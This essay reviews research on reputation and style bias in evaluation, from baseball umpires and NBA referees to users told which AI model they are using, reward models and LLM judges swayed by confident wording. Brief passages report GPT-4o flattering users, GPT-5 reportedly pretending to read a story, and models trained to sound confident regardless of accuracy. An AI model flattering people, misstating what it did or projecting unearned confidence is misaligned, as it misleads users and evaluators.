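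FanSided's *MLB's ABS challenge data just proved what hitters have known for years* (2026) argues that the first six weeks of challenges proved that umpires are swayed by who is batting. Challenged calls are a poor sample because players choose which calls to challenge, and catchers differ greatly in how well they choose. J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, while William Contreras, who made more than any other catcher, won 57%. A better test would repeat Kim and King's analysis on every called pitch of 2026, first with the umpires' original calls and then with the final calls after challenges. Comparing the results would show how much favouritism the challenges removed and how much remained.

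Umpires may also have changed their calls to avoid public correction. Fox News (2026) cites an analysis by Ben Clemens of the statistics site FanGraphs, which found that the called strike zone had shrunk at the top and sides since 2025. Early in the season, 9.6% of batters walked, up from 8.4% the year before. The smaller zone could hurt control pitchers more than others, because they used to get the benefit of the doubt on borderline pitches. But it could just as easily take the same number of strikes from every pitcher and leave the stars' advantage intact.

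### Telling referees about their bias

A basketball study of racial bias, rather than reputation bias, tested whether officials become fairer once they learn of their bias. In 2007 Price and Wolfers had reported that referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA) called more fouls on a player when fewer of them shared his race. The finding, based on data from 1991 to 2002, received wide media coverage that May.

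Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then compared games before and after the coverage. The bias had continued in the seasons after the original data ended, but it disappeared once the story was in the news. They found no sign of it over the following four years and concluded that individual referees had probably become aware of their bias and changed how they made decisions. According to Time, the NBA continued to reject the original research.

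The bias had continued before May 2007, so a gradual decline is a less likely explanation. But every referee was exposed to the news at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. They may also have responded more to public criticism than to new knowledge about themselves, so a private warning to judges might achieve less.

Reputation may also be harder to ignore than race, because an umpire knows that some pitchers throw more strikes, while a referee has no good reason to think that a player's race makes a foul more likely. Courty found that skating judges kept relying on earlier results despite instructions not to. Kim and King described their findings in the New York Times in 2014, so a researcher could test the effect of awareness by comparing All-Star pitchers' advantage before and after the article. Umpires' accuracy has steadily improved, however, which would make any change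 harder to attribute to the article.

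## People told which AI model they are using

Researchers can't check people's opinions of a chatbot against an objective record, so to study the effect of a model's reputation, they keep the model the same and change what they tell people about it.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied 162 American workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies. Each participant used one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5) or one of three Claude models from Anthropic. Beforehand, each saw a web page introducing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third, the Oversold group, read about a better model than the one they got, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it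 was GPT-5. The remaining third, the Undersold group, read about a worse model.

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks, with a $10 bonus for the best entry in each. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. They also rated the model before and after using it. Their average ratings before use were:

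| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap of 0.67 points in perceived intelligence is about two thirds of a standard deviation. It understates the effect of the page, because a third of the Oversold group and a third of the Undersold group read about the same middle-ranking models. If those two subgroups gave similar ratings, the pages for the best models must have raised perceived intelligence by one point compared with the pages for the worst.

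According to one sentence in the paper, participants took the initial survey before they saw the web page, which would mean the page could not have caused the gap. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

### The gap after use

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed with use but did not close. However, they report only how much the ratings changed, not the groups' average ratings after use or a test of the remaining difference. The Undersold group's ratings rose, the Oversold group's fell, and the changes were larger when the page was further from the truth. These changes show that the gap shrank, but if it had disappeared, each group's ratings would have moved in the same direction as they did, and by even more.

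A simple comparison of the groups' ratings after use would also be hard to interpret, because the groups used different models. Two thirds of the Oversold group had the weakest model in its family, and two thirds of the Undersold group had the strongest. If the Oversold group still gave higher ratings, the page's influence would have to be greater than the gap in ratings. The researchers have the data to make the fair comparison, which is between people who used the same model after reading different pages.

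GPT-5 scored the finished work. Each step up in the real model's rank raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations, while each step from Undersold to Oversold was associated with a rise of 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.28). Morabito and colleagues conclude that quality depended on the real model and not on the page. But their figures imply that, with the model's rank held constant, the 95% confidence interval for the full difference between Oversold and Undersold is about −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. Overselling is therefore unlikely to harm people's work much, but it could improve the work considerably.

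The judge, GPT-5, may also have exaggerated the advantage of the best OpenAI model, since it had helped produce some of the work it scored. Human raters checked a sample without knowing which model or page each participant had seen. GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with theirs for work done with Claude models, but only 0.18 for work done with OpenAI models.

The quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when people said the model had met or exceeded their expectations, and when they felt more capable afterward. The link with expectations is unsurprising, because saying that a model fell short of expectations is close to rating it lower than before. The lack of a link with quality may partly reflect noisy scores, since human raters' scores for the same work had an average correlation of only 0.30.

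The Oversold group also sent more and shorter messages on the initials task, and their final phrases were about twice as close to the model's own wording as the Undersold group's. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the page, but most of the Oversold group were using weak models and may have kept asking because the answers were poor.

### Does this apply to leaderboards?

Morabito and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their claim that the preference data behind public leaderboards reflect how expectations are managed at least as much as the models themselves. Their participants gave a general impression of one model whose name they thought they knew, whereas Arena voters compare replies from two unnamed models.

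Write a person's opinion of model A as q_A + e_A, where q_A is the quality of its reply and e_A is the effect of what the person expects from it. A vote between A and B then depends on

(q_A + e_A) − (q_B + e_B) = (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

A voter who doesn't know which model is which expects the same of both, so high or low expectations give neither an advantage. Expectations affect the vote only if the voter recognises one of the models, for example by its tone. Morabito and colleagues accept that hiding names works only when users can't identify the models from their replies.

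To support the words "at least as much", they would also need to compare how much the page and the real model each affected ratings given after use. They don't report this comparison.

Their warning is more convincing for satisfaction surveys and in-app ratings, where users know what they are rating. The direction of the bias may depend on the question. Heavy advertising could raise a model's ratings for intelligence but lower its ratings for whether it met expectations.

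### "Old", "new" and "eco-friendly"

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people four pairs of products to try: computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version was labelled "new" and the order in which people tried them. They presented the results at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

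In the comparison with the highest figure, 77% of participants (37 of 48) preferred the version labelled "new". If the labels made no difference, a split that lopsided would appear for at least one of four products in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The "new" label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%.

For the chatbots, by contrast, ratings depended on which one a person preferred, and the preferred one scored up to 11.6% higher. This gap is not a label effect, because people give higher ratings to the product they prefer, and would do so even if half of them had preferred the "old" chatbot. The label could have raised ratings indirectly by changing which chatbot people preferred, but the 11.6% doesn't measure that.

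Some participants may have favoured the "new" version to please the researchers, assuming the researchers had invented it. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people favoured whichever of two identical options they believed the researcher had made. But participants also missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, which is harder to explain by politeness alone, though they may have tried harder with it. *Consumer Mere Newness Bias* describes a similar preference for recently released goods over older ones of identical quality, and reports it even for rolls of a die, where no roll can be better than another.

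A label can also lower expectations. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 British Prolific workers a choice of two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were really GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. When people saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model. When the researchers added energy labels, with a B for the three-star model and an F for the five-star model, 39.3% chose the three-star model.

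Among the people who saw the energy labels, the 68 who chose the efficient model were less satisfied (median 5.33) than the 105 who chose the powerful one (median 6.00). They also rated their model's quality lower, at 5.00 compared with 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people had a worse experience because they expected one.

That may be right, but the researchers randomly assigned the energy labels, while participants chose their own models. People willing to give up two stars to save electricity may be less enthusiastic about AI to begin with. A better test would compare everyone who saw the energy labels with everyone who did not. The labels led an extra 35% of people to choose the efficient model, so if choosing it lowered satisfaction by 0.67 points, the labels should have lowered the whole group's average by about 0.23. Klesel and Messer have published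 their data, so anyone can check, although a difference that small may be hard to detect. Even a clear result would not show that the "eco-friendly" image lowered satisfaction, since the efficient model also had fewer stars.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

People don't always prefer the new version. Researchers at HSE University describe a "baby duck syndrome", in which users judge every update to an interface against the version they learned first. In their experiment, seeing the updated version again reduced the bias. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study had not spent months with the "old" chatbot, as many ChatGPT users had with GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

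Within hours, users were complaining that GPT-5 was cold and robotic. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option about a day after removing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that it remained in ChatGPT until February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments from users, including a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost friend and others who found the new model's reasoning worse or wanted to be able to choose. A Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) complained that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story.

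All these people knew which model they were using, so we can't tell from the complaints alone whether they were reacting to the replies or to the news that OpenAI had taken away their favourite model. Two blind tests that August provide some evidence.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran and paid for the larger documented test. Its 490 vetted, paid evaluators wrote prompts on personal subjects, such as requests for sensitive life advice, and compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. Across 850 conversations, they preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%, with ties in 9%.

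Surge AI concludes that its evaluators showed a clear preference for GPT-4o, but the numbers are weaker than that. If p and q are the shares preferring each model and n is the number of conversations, the standard error of the margin between them is

√[(p + q − (p − q)²) / n] = √[(0.91 − 0.0025) / 850] = 0.033

The margin is therefore 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 11. The interval should probably be wider, because some evaluators contributed more than one conversation. The result is compatible with a modest preference for GPT-4o or with none.

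The evaluators, who didn't know the models' names, found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and less robotic than GPT-5, although they flagged more than half of both models' replies as robotic. They also found excessive flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's. This is much the same difference in tone that people had complained about, so the complaints were probably not just a reaction to the name.

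An anonymous developer who posts as @flowersslop created the other test, a public website where visitors chose between pairs of replies. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people chose both to take the test and to post their results, so they may not be typical of the site's visitors, let alone of ChatGPT's users.

The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they were too easy to tell apart. But this made the test less relevant to the complaints. If people missed GPT-4o's long, warm replies full of emojis, shortening every reply removed part of what they missed. Surge AI's evaluators saw more of each model's normal style, but regular ChatGPT users among them might have recognised GPT-4o by it.

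The results also depend on what people ask about. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard based on comparisons ordinary users make during normal chats. GPT-5 Chat ranked first in the preliminary results, after adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Scale AI separately examined why versions of GPT-5 that spend longer reasoning ranked only around twentieth. Both August tests used the chat version, so they provide little evidence about complaints from people using a reasoning version.

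People can prefer an older model's conversation even when a newer model does better on benchmarks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), human annotators tended to prefer GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and an analysis of 60 replies suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging. Some of GPT-5's critics may similarly have had good reason to prefer the older model's style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign to keep GPT-4o as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Both explanations can be true, since a person can be attached to a model because of how it writes.

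Neither August test can show how much the names mattered, because neither included a condition in which people saw them. Measuring that effect would require recruiting people who had complained and showing them the same pairs of replies with true names, swapped names and no names. If they still preferred GPT-4o's replies when those carried GPT-5's name, the style would explain their preference. Comparing isolated replies would not measure the loss of a familiar companion or of the right to choose, which also upset some people.

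### Raters who recognise the source

Hiding a name is not enough if the rater can guess it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), Wang, Xing and colleagues asked 19 researchers and students who work on language technology to tell human writing from machine writing in nine languages. The participants were right 87.6% of the time on average. Human texts had more concrete details, such as names and dates, while machine texts tended to be formulaic and neatly formatted.

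For six collections of texts, ten annotators then compared a human text with two machine texts on the same subject and chose their favourite or rejected all three. They generally preferred human writing when they could identify it. On Russian news, for example, one annotator recognised the human text every time and favoured it, while two less accurate annotators favoured machine text. Annotators preferred machine text at least two thirds of the time for the Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, where they found the source harder to identify.

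Wang and colleagues suggest that people are biased towards human authors when they recognise them but otherwise tend to prefer machine text. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because two of the three texts came from machines, so an annotator choosing at random would pick a machine text two thirds of the time. The preference for human writing that people could identify is more striking, because random choice would favour the human text only a third of the time.

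It is not clear that recognition caused the preference. A reader who notices that a machine-written essay is vague may identify its source and dislike it for the same reason. Recognition and preference could also be correlated because human and machine texts differ more in some collections than in others. Annotators identified the source of answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, almost perfectly. Yet most annotators preferred the machine's replies to emotional questions there, partly because some of the human replies were unkind.

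Researchers could separate the effect of recognizing a model from the effect of text quality by asking annotators to guess the source of each text and then giving some of them false information about it. If a person's preference changed with the information while the text stayed the same, their belief about the source would have caused the change.

### Ordinary users and trained raters

Only Surge AI's paid, vetted evaluators closely resemble the professional preference raters AI developers employ. Wang and colleagues' annotators were experts in language technology, but they worked on a research project and chose by their own taste. The Prolific workers in the web-page and energy-label studies were ordinary users giving opinions of a chatbot they had just tried, and Ma and colleagues' participants also judged the products as users. The website's visitors were volunteers from the public.

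None of these studies told trained raters which model had written a reply, so the evidence that how a model is presented changes people's opinions comes from ordinary users. Trained raters may be less easily influenced, because they follow instructions and often have to give reasons for their ratings. But reputation influenced even experienced skating judges and baseball umpires, and a rater who works with AI every day probably has stronger opinions about the leading models than a casual user does.

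Surge AI could test this with little change to its method. Its evaluators could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5, seeing the models' true names in one set of conversations and swapped names in another. With 850 conversations in each set, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point change in the margin between the models.

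## Confident wording and the ratings it earns

Raters can still detect a confident tone when the model's name is hidden, because the tone is in the text. Its influence on scores is therefore a style effect. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the first careful test of how this tone affects human raters.

They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions varied the wording. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", one told it to sound cautious and uncertain, and two others asked for simple or complex language. One group of Prolific workers scored the 1,500 outputs for overall quality. A second marked errors, with instructions to look facts up, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The instructions might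 also have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals to answer, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the outputs:

| Instruction to the model | Marked wrong by Prolific workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
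| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious outputs, about a fifth of that rate for ordinary ones and less than a tenth for assertive ones. Complexity made little difference to how many errors they reported.

The researchers' figures for cautious and assertive outputs match 6 errors in 48 outputs and 14 in 57, so the difference in true errors could be chance. The workers' figures rest on several times as many outputs, so chance is a less likely explanation for them. But the experiment did not hold content fixed, and cautious outputs tended to be shorter and contain fewer facts that could be wrong. The researchers who supplied the "true" rates also knew what they were testing. Raters probably missed more errors in assertive text, but we can't tell from the study how many they would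 have caught had the same sentences been worded more cautiously.

Hosking and colleagues combined ratings in a way that made the workers look worse than they were individually. They used the most common verdict among the people who rated an output, so an error that only one rater in four noticed did not count. A trimmed mean likewise discards the score of a lone rater who notices an error the others miss.

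Assertiveness correlated more strongly with overall quality scores (0.68) than complexity did (0.53), and the cautious outputs scored worst. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive. The instruction to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered quality scores more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Raters may therefore have scored the cautious outputs lower partly because more of them gave no answer.

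In that earlier part, raters also saw some answers to a different question. They correctly called these irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though answering a different question doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced the specific marks, as may also have happened with skating's component marks.

### From raters to reward models

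If raters prefer confident answers, training chatbots with reward models based on those ratings should make the chatbots sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues offered only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a reward model, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in many other respects.

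Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared earlier and later versions of the same models. The original GPT-3 expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the version trained on human feedback did the opposite. The researchers then searched four preference datasets for the cause. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters disliked doubt but didn't favor expressions of certainty, and plain statements did best. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements, which already sound confident, about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that began with a phrase like "I'm certain".

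The hedged texts in these datasets may also have had worse content, so their wording may not explain why they lost votes. But a reward model trained on the same data reacted to wording far more strongly than the raters had. It gave short statements about capital cities an average of 4.03 points when they were plain, 0.82 when they expressed certainty and −1.86 when they expressed doubt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers usually use to fit reward models, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful statements implies that raters would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the data, they had preferred plain text only about 9% more often. The comparison is rough because the short statements differed in little except wording, but it suggests that training can turn a mild dislike of hedging into near-certain rejection.

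Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, held the answer fixed. They added a line stating either low confidence (0 to 3) or high confidence (7 to 10) to identical answers, and the reward models consistently preferred the high number, even on answers that the dataset marked as the worse of a pair. One of their two remedies changes the reward during training to

r = q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5)

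where q is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point better than average gains 0.8 points by stating a confidence of 0.9, and an answer one point worse than average loses 0.8. Stating confidence becomes a bet on the answer's quality. Both remedies brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. But q still comes from a reward model, so a false answer that the reward model likes earns a bonus for being stated confidently.

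These results come from models that date from 2024 or earlier. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer reward models, all near the top of a public leaderboard, and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%.

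Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias without retraining the models. They averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over hedged answers and over plain ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the component along this direction from each answer's activations before the model calculated the reward. Afterwards, the models tended to score plain wording higher on questions they could answer and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

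A related correction for stated confidence was less reliable. In one model, it raised the correlation between the confidence level the model rewarded and its ability to pick the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the same full-strength correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a weaker version did no harm.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, found a smaller effect in some of the same reward models. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, includes 351 pairs of answers that people had already ranked. A language model rewrote the better answer in each pair to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. After the rewriting, two recent reward models from the developer Skywork reversed 6–7% of their previously correct verdicts, and the other five models reversed 19–28%.

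The Skywork models may have done better here because the answers were longer, and a full answer gives a reward model more to judge than a one-line answer with a hedge in front. The benchmark may also be too easy. Its makers tried to discard rewrites that had changed the quality by keeping a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the better answer, but this would also have discarded pairs in which the confident tone misled Gemini.

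### Language-model judges and expressions of doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for testing whether such phrases sway language-model judges. Its makers collected the 20 expressions of certainty and the 20 of doubt that language models used most, had GPT-4o work them into existing answers, and had people check the results. In the first task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts on 1,000 answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct:

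| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

Hedging made four of the five judges more likely to call an answer wrong, whether or not it was correct. This bias lowered their accuracy on correct answers and raised it on incorrect ones. Over all 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. GPT-4 Turbo instead accepted slightly more answers, both correct and incorrect, when they were hedged. Expressions of certainty had smaller effects and more often lowered an answer's chance of being accepted than raised it, which matches the preference for plain statements in the human data.

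The EMBER paper concludes that larger models are less swayed by these phrases. That holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o penalised hedged answers in this task more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

In the second task, judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Hedging only the correct answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

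Expressions of doubt can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time, a drop of about 270 Elo points. A real model would hedge only some of its answers. If GPT-4o hedged one in ten, and those were otherwise similar to the rest, its win rate would drop to about 55%.

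Nine human judges did a version of the first task with 100 answers in each style. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a drop of about five points, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up. This result is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' findings because the EMBER judges had a reference answer, while Hosking's raters had to look facts up and some probably relied on tone instead.

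More recent judges are less swayed by confident wording. In JudgeBiasBench, assertive rewriting overturned 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, but only 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these reversals are probably inconsistency rather than bias, since across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong ones to right ones, a net loss of 2% of its verdicts. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, had the worst result, at 68.4%. Picking at random would overturn only half of a judge's correct verdicts, so Prometheus must have favoured the confident answers.

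*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives less convincing examples from job interviews. Llama-3.1-8B gave a mark of 1 to an answer about handling feedback that began "I try to take it constructively", with the explanation that the answer lacked detail. The paper suggests that the tentative wording caused the low mark, but the answer was a single general sentence, so the judge's explanation may be right.

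Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made the test harder by always phrasing the wrong answer assertively and the correct one with doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer in 99.0% of 500 pairs, Gemma 4 in 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. Invented citations misled all three far more often than a confident tone did. The paper gives no results for neutrally worded answers, so the errors could be due to tone or to questions the judges would have got wrong anyway. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a well-known public benchmark, so the judges may already have learned the answers, which would make tone less likely to sway them.

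A warning about confident phrasing raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 96.0%, and asking it to check its first verdict for bias raised it to 96.2%. Each roughly halved its errors. But the less confident answer was always correct in this test, so a judge that responded to the warning by always choosing that answer would have scored 100%. To show that the warning made the judge fairer, Yin and colleagues would need to include pairs in which the confident answer is correct.

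### Nine strategies and a different kind of style

In April 2026, Sadman Kabir Soumik published *Judging the Judges*, a broader comparison of remedies that shares its title with the two sports papers. It tests nine strategies, including an ordinary prompt, on five judges and identifies style as the largest bias. "Style" here means only formatting. Each pair presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. The study didn't test confident wording, so it doesn't show that confident wording is a larger bias than the others.

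Soumik measured style bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The effect of answer order was never above 0.04. Llama's preference for longer answers, at 0.44, was slightly stronger than its preference for markdown.

Readers might find formatted text easier to use, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. The gap is large, although two people are too few to establish what readers want.

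In the most successful strategy, the judge reasoned step by step, scored both answers against a list of criteria, and then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. On 400 ordinary comparisons, this strategy raised agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash. Llama gained 4.5 points, but the evidence for that gain is weaker after allowing for the number of comparisons. No strategy significantly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

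The same combination did little to reduce formatting bias. Claude's bias towards markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, although its agreement with people improved by more than eleven points. A developer who checked only agreement would have thought the judge was fixed. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better, reducing the bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini Pro.

Strategies that helped on ordinary comparisons could also lower accuracy on a set of trick questions, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks good. The combined strategy reduced Llama's accuracy on this set from 66.5% to 53.5%. Swapping the order of the answers turned correct verdicts into ties. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy on the same set from 74% to 87%.

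Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. Leaderboards can instead correct for formatting statistically after the votes are in. Either approach works for bullet points, since they are unrelated to whether an answer is true. Removing every "I'm not sure" is riskier because the phrase may be informative.

### When confidence is evidence

People often sound sure because they know what they are talking about, and the same can be true of models. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind and knows only that exactly one is right. If the two answers' errors are independent, the chance that the confident one is right is

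(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.47) = 0.71

A rater who can't check an answer should favor the confident one, just as an umpire unsure of a pitch should consider the count. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) offers some support for this, since people rated genuine answers 9.5 points more confident than invented ones. However, they may have perceived less confidence in answers they already doubted.

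This defence fails when the judge can check the answer. EMBER's judges had the reference answer in the first task, so the hedge added no information about whether the answer was correct, but most of them still marked the hedged answer down.

Rewarding confident wording also makes it weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can learn to sound sure without being right more often. People have some reason not to sound surer than they are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which confident speakers seemed persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong. A preference rater usually sees one answer from an unnamed model and never learns whether it was right, so the model's reputation doesn't suffer. If training rewards confident wording regardless of accuracy, models will use it for right and wrong answers alike, and the 71% will drift towards 50%.

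Even where confidence is informative, it doesn't follow that a confident answer deserves a higher mark than the same answer with a hedge. Suppose that confident wording tells the reader there is a 95% chance that the answer is correct, and hedged wording tells the reader 60%. The Brier score, a standard way to mark forecasts, can be written as

score = 1 − (c − y)²

where c is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The scores are then:

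| | Confident | Hedged | Effect of rewarding confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 0.84 | Favours the better version |
| Incorrect answer | 0.10 | 0.64 | Favours the worse version |

Fein and colleagues propose that an ideal reward model would rank a confident correct answer highest and a confident wrong one lowest. Rewarding confidence is harmless when the judge compares two versions of a correct answer. It is an error when both versions are wrong, and a worse error when it ranks a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

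A judge who doesn't know whether an answer is correct can still work out which wording deserves the higher rating. Confident wording gains 0.16 points if the answer is right and loses 0.54 if it is wrong, so it raises the score on average only if the answer has at least a 77.5% chance of being correct. The confident answers that Zhou and colleagues collected in 2023 were right only 53% of the time. That was more often than the hedged answers, but most of the confident ones should still have been worded less confidently.

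Hedges help readers only if they appear where the model is likely to be wrong. In one experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on correct turns, and people became no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also found that models' expressions of confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy.

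A judge therefore shouldn't reward hedging for its own sake either. A fairer procedure would assess correctness and confidence separately. One judge would check the answer with every expression of certainty and doubt removed, and a second step would compare the confidence of the original wording with that judge's verdict. The training remedy from Leng and colleagues already follows this order, but it uses a reward model for the first verdict, where a reference answer or a fact-checker would be safer.

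## Language-model judges shown a model's name

An experimenter can add or remove a model's name without changing the answer being judged, whereas removing a confident tone requires rewriting the answer. Language-model judges are also easier to test than people. Each new conversation starts with no memory of earlier scores, so the same judge can score the same text hundreds of times under different names.

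A judge may score a text higher when the prompt attributes it to Claude because its training data links the brand with good writing, because the judge is itself Claude and favours its own name, or because it treats Claude as a stronger model than the alternatives. If brand matters, judges from different companies should favour the same names. If judges favour themselves, each should favour its own name. If judges favour stronger models, the name of a highly capable model should raise scores more than the name of a weaker one from the same company.

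Early tests measured only whether showing a model's name affected judges. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) called the effect of showing model names instead of anonymous labels "compassion fade", after people's tendency to pay less attention to anonymous individuals. The paper left human raters out of this test on the assumption that model names were unlikely to affect them. The web-page experiment by Morabito and colleagues has since contradicted that assumption. *BiasScope* (2026) compares the effect to a preference for or against well-known brands. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that names and several other cues affected judges less when they reasoned before answering.

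### Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, compared how different model names affect judgments. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models judged all 30 posts, choosing the best for each title and rating every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts without names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names, so that every post appeared once under each name.

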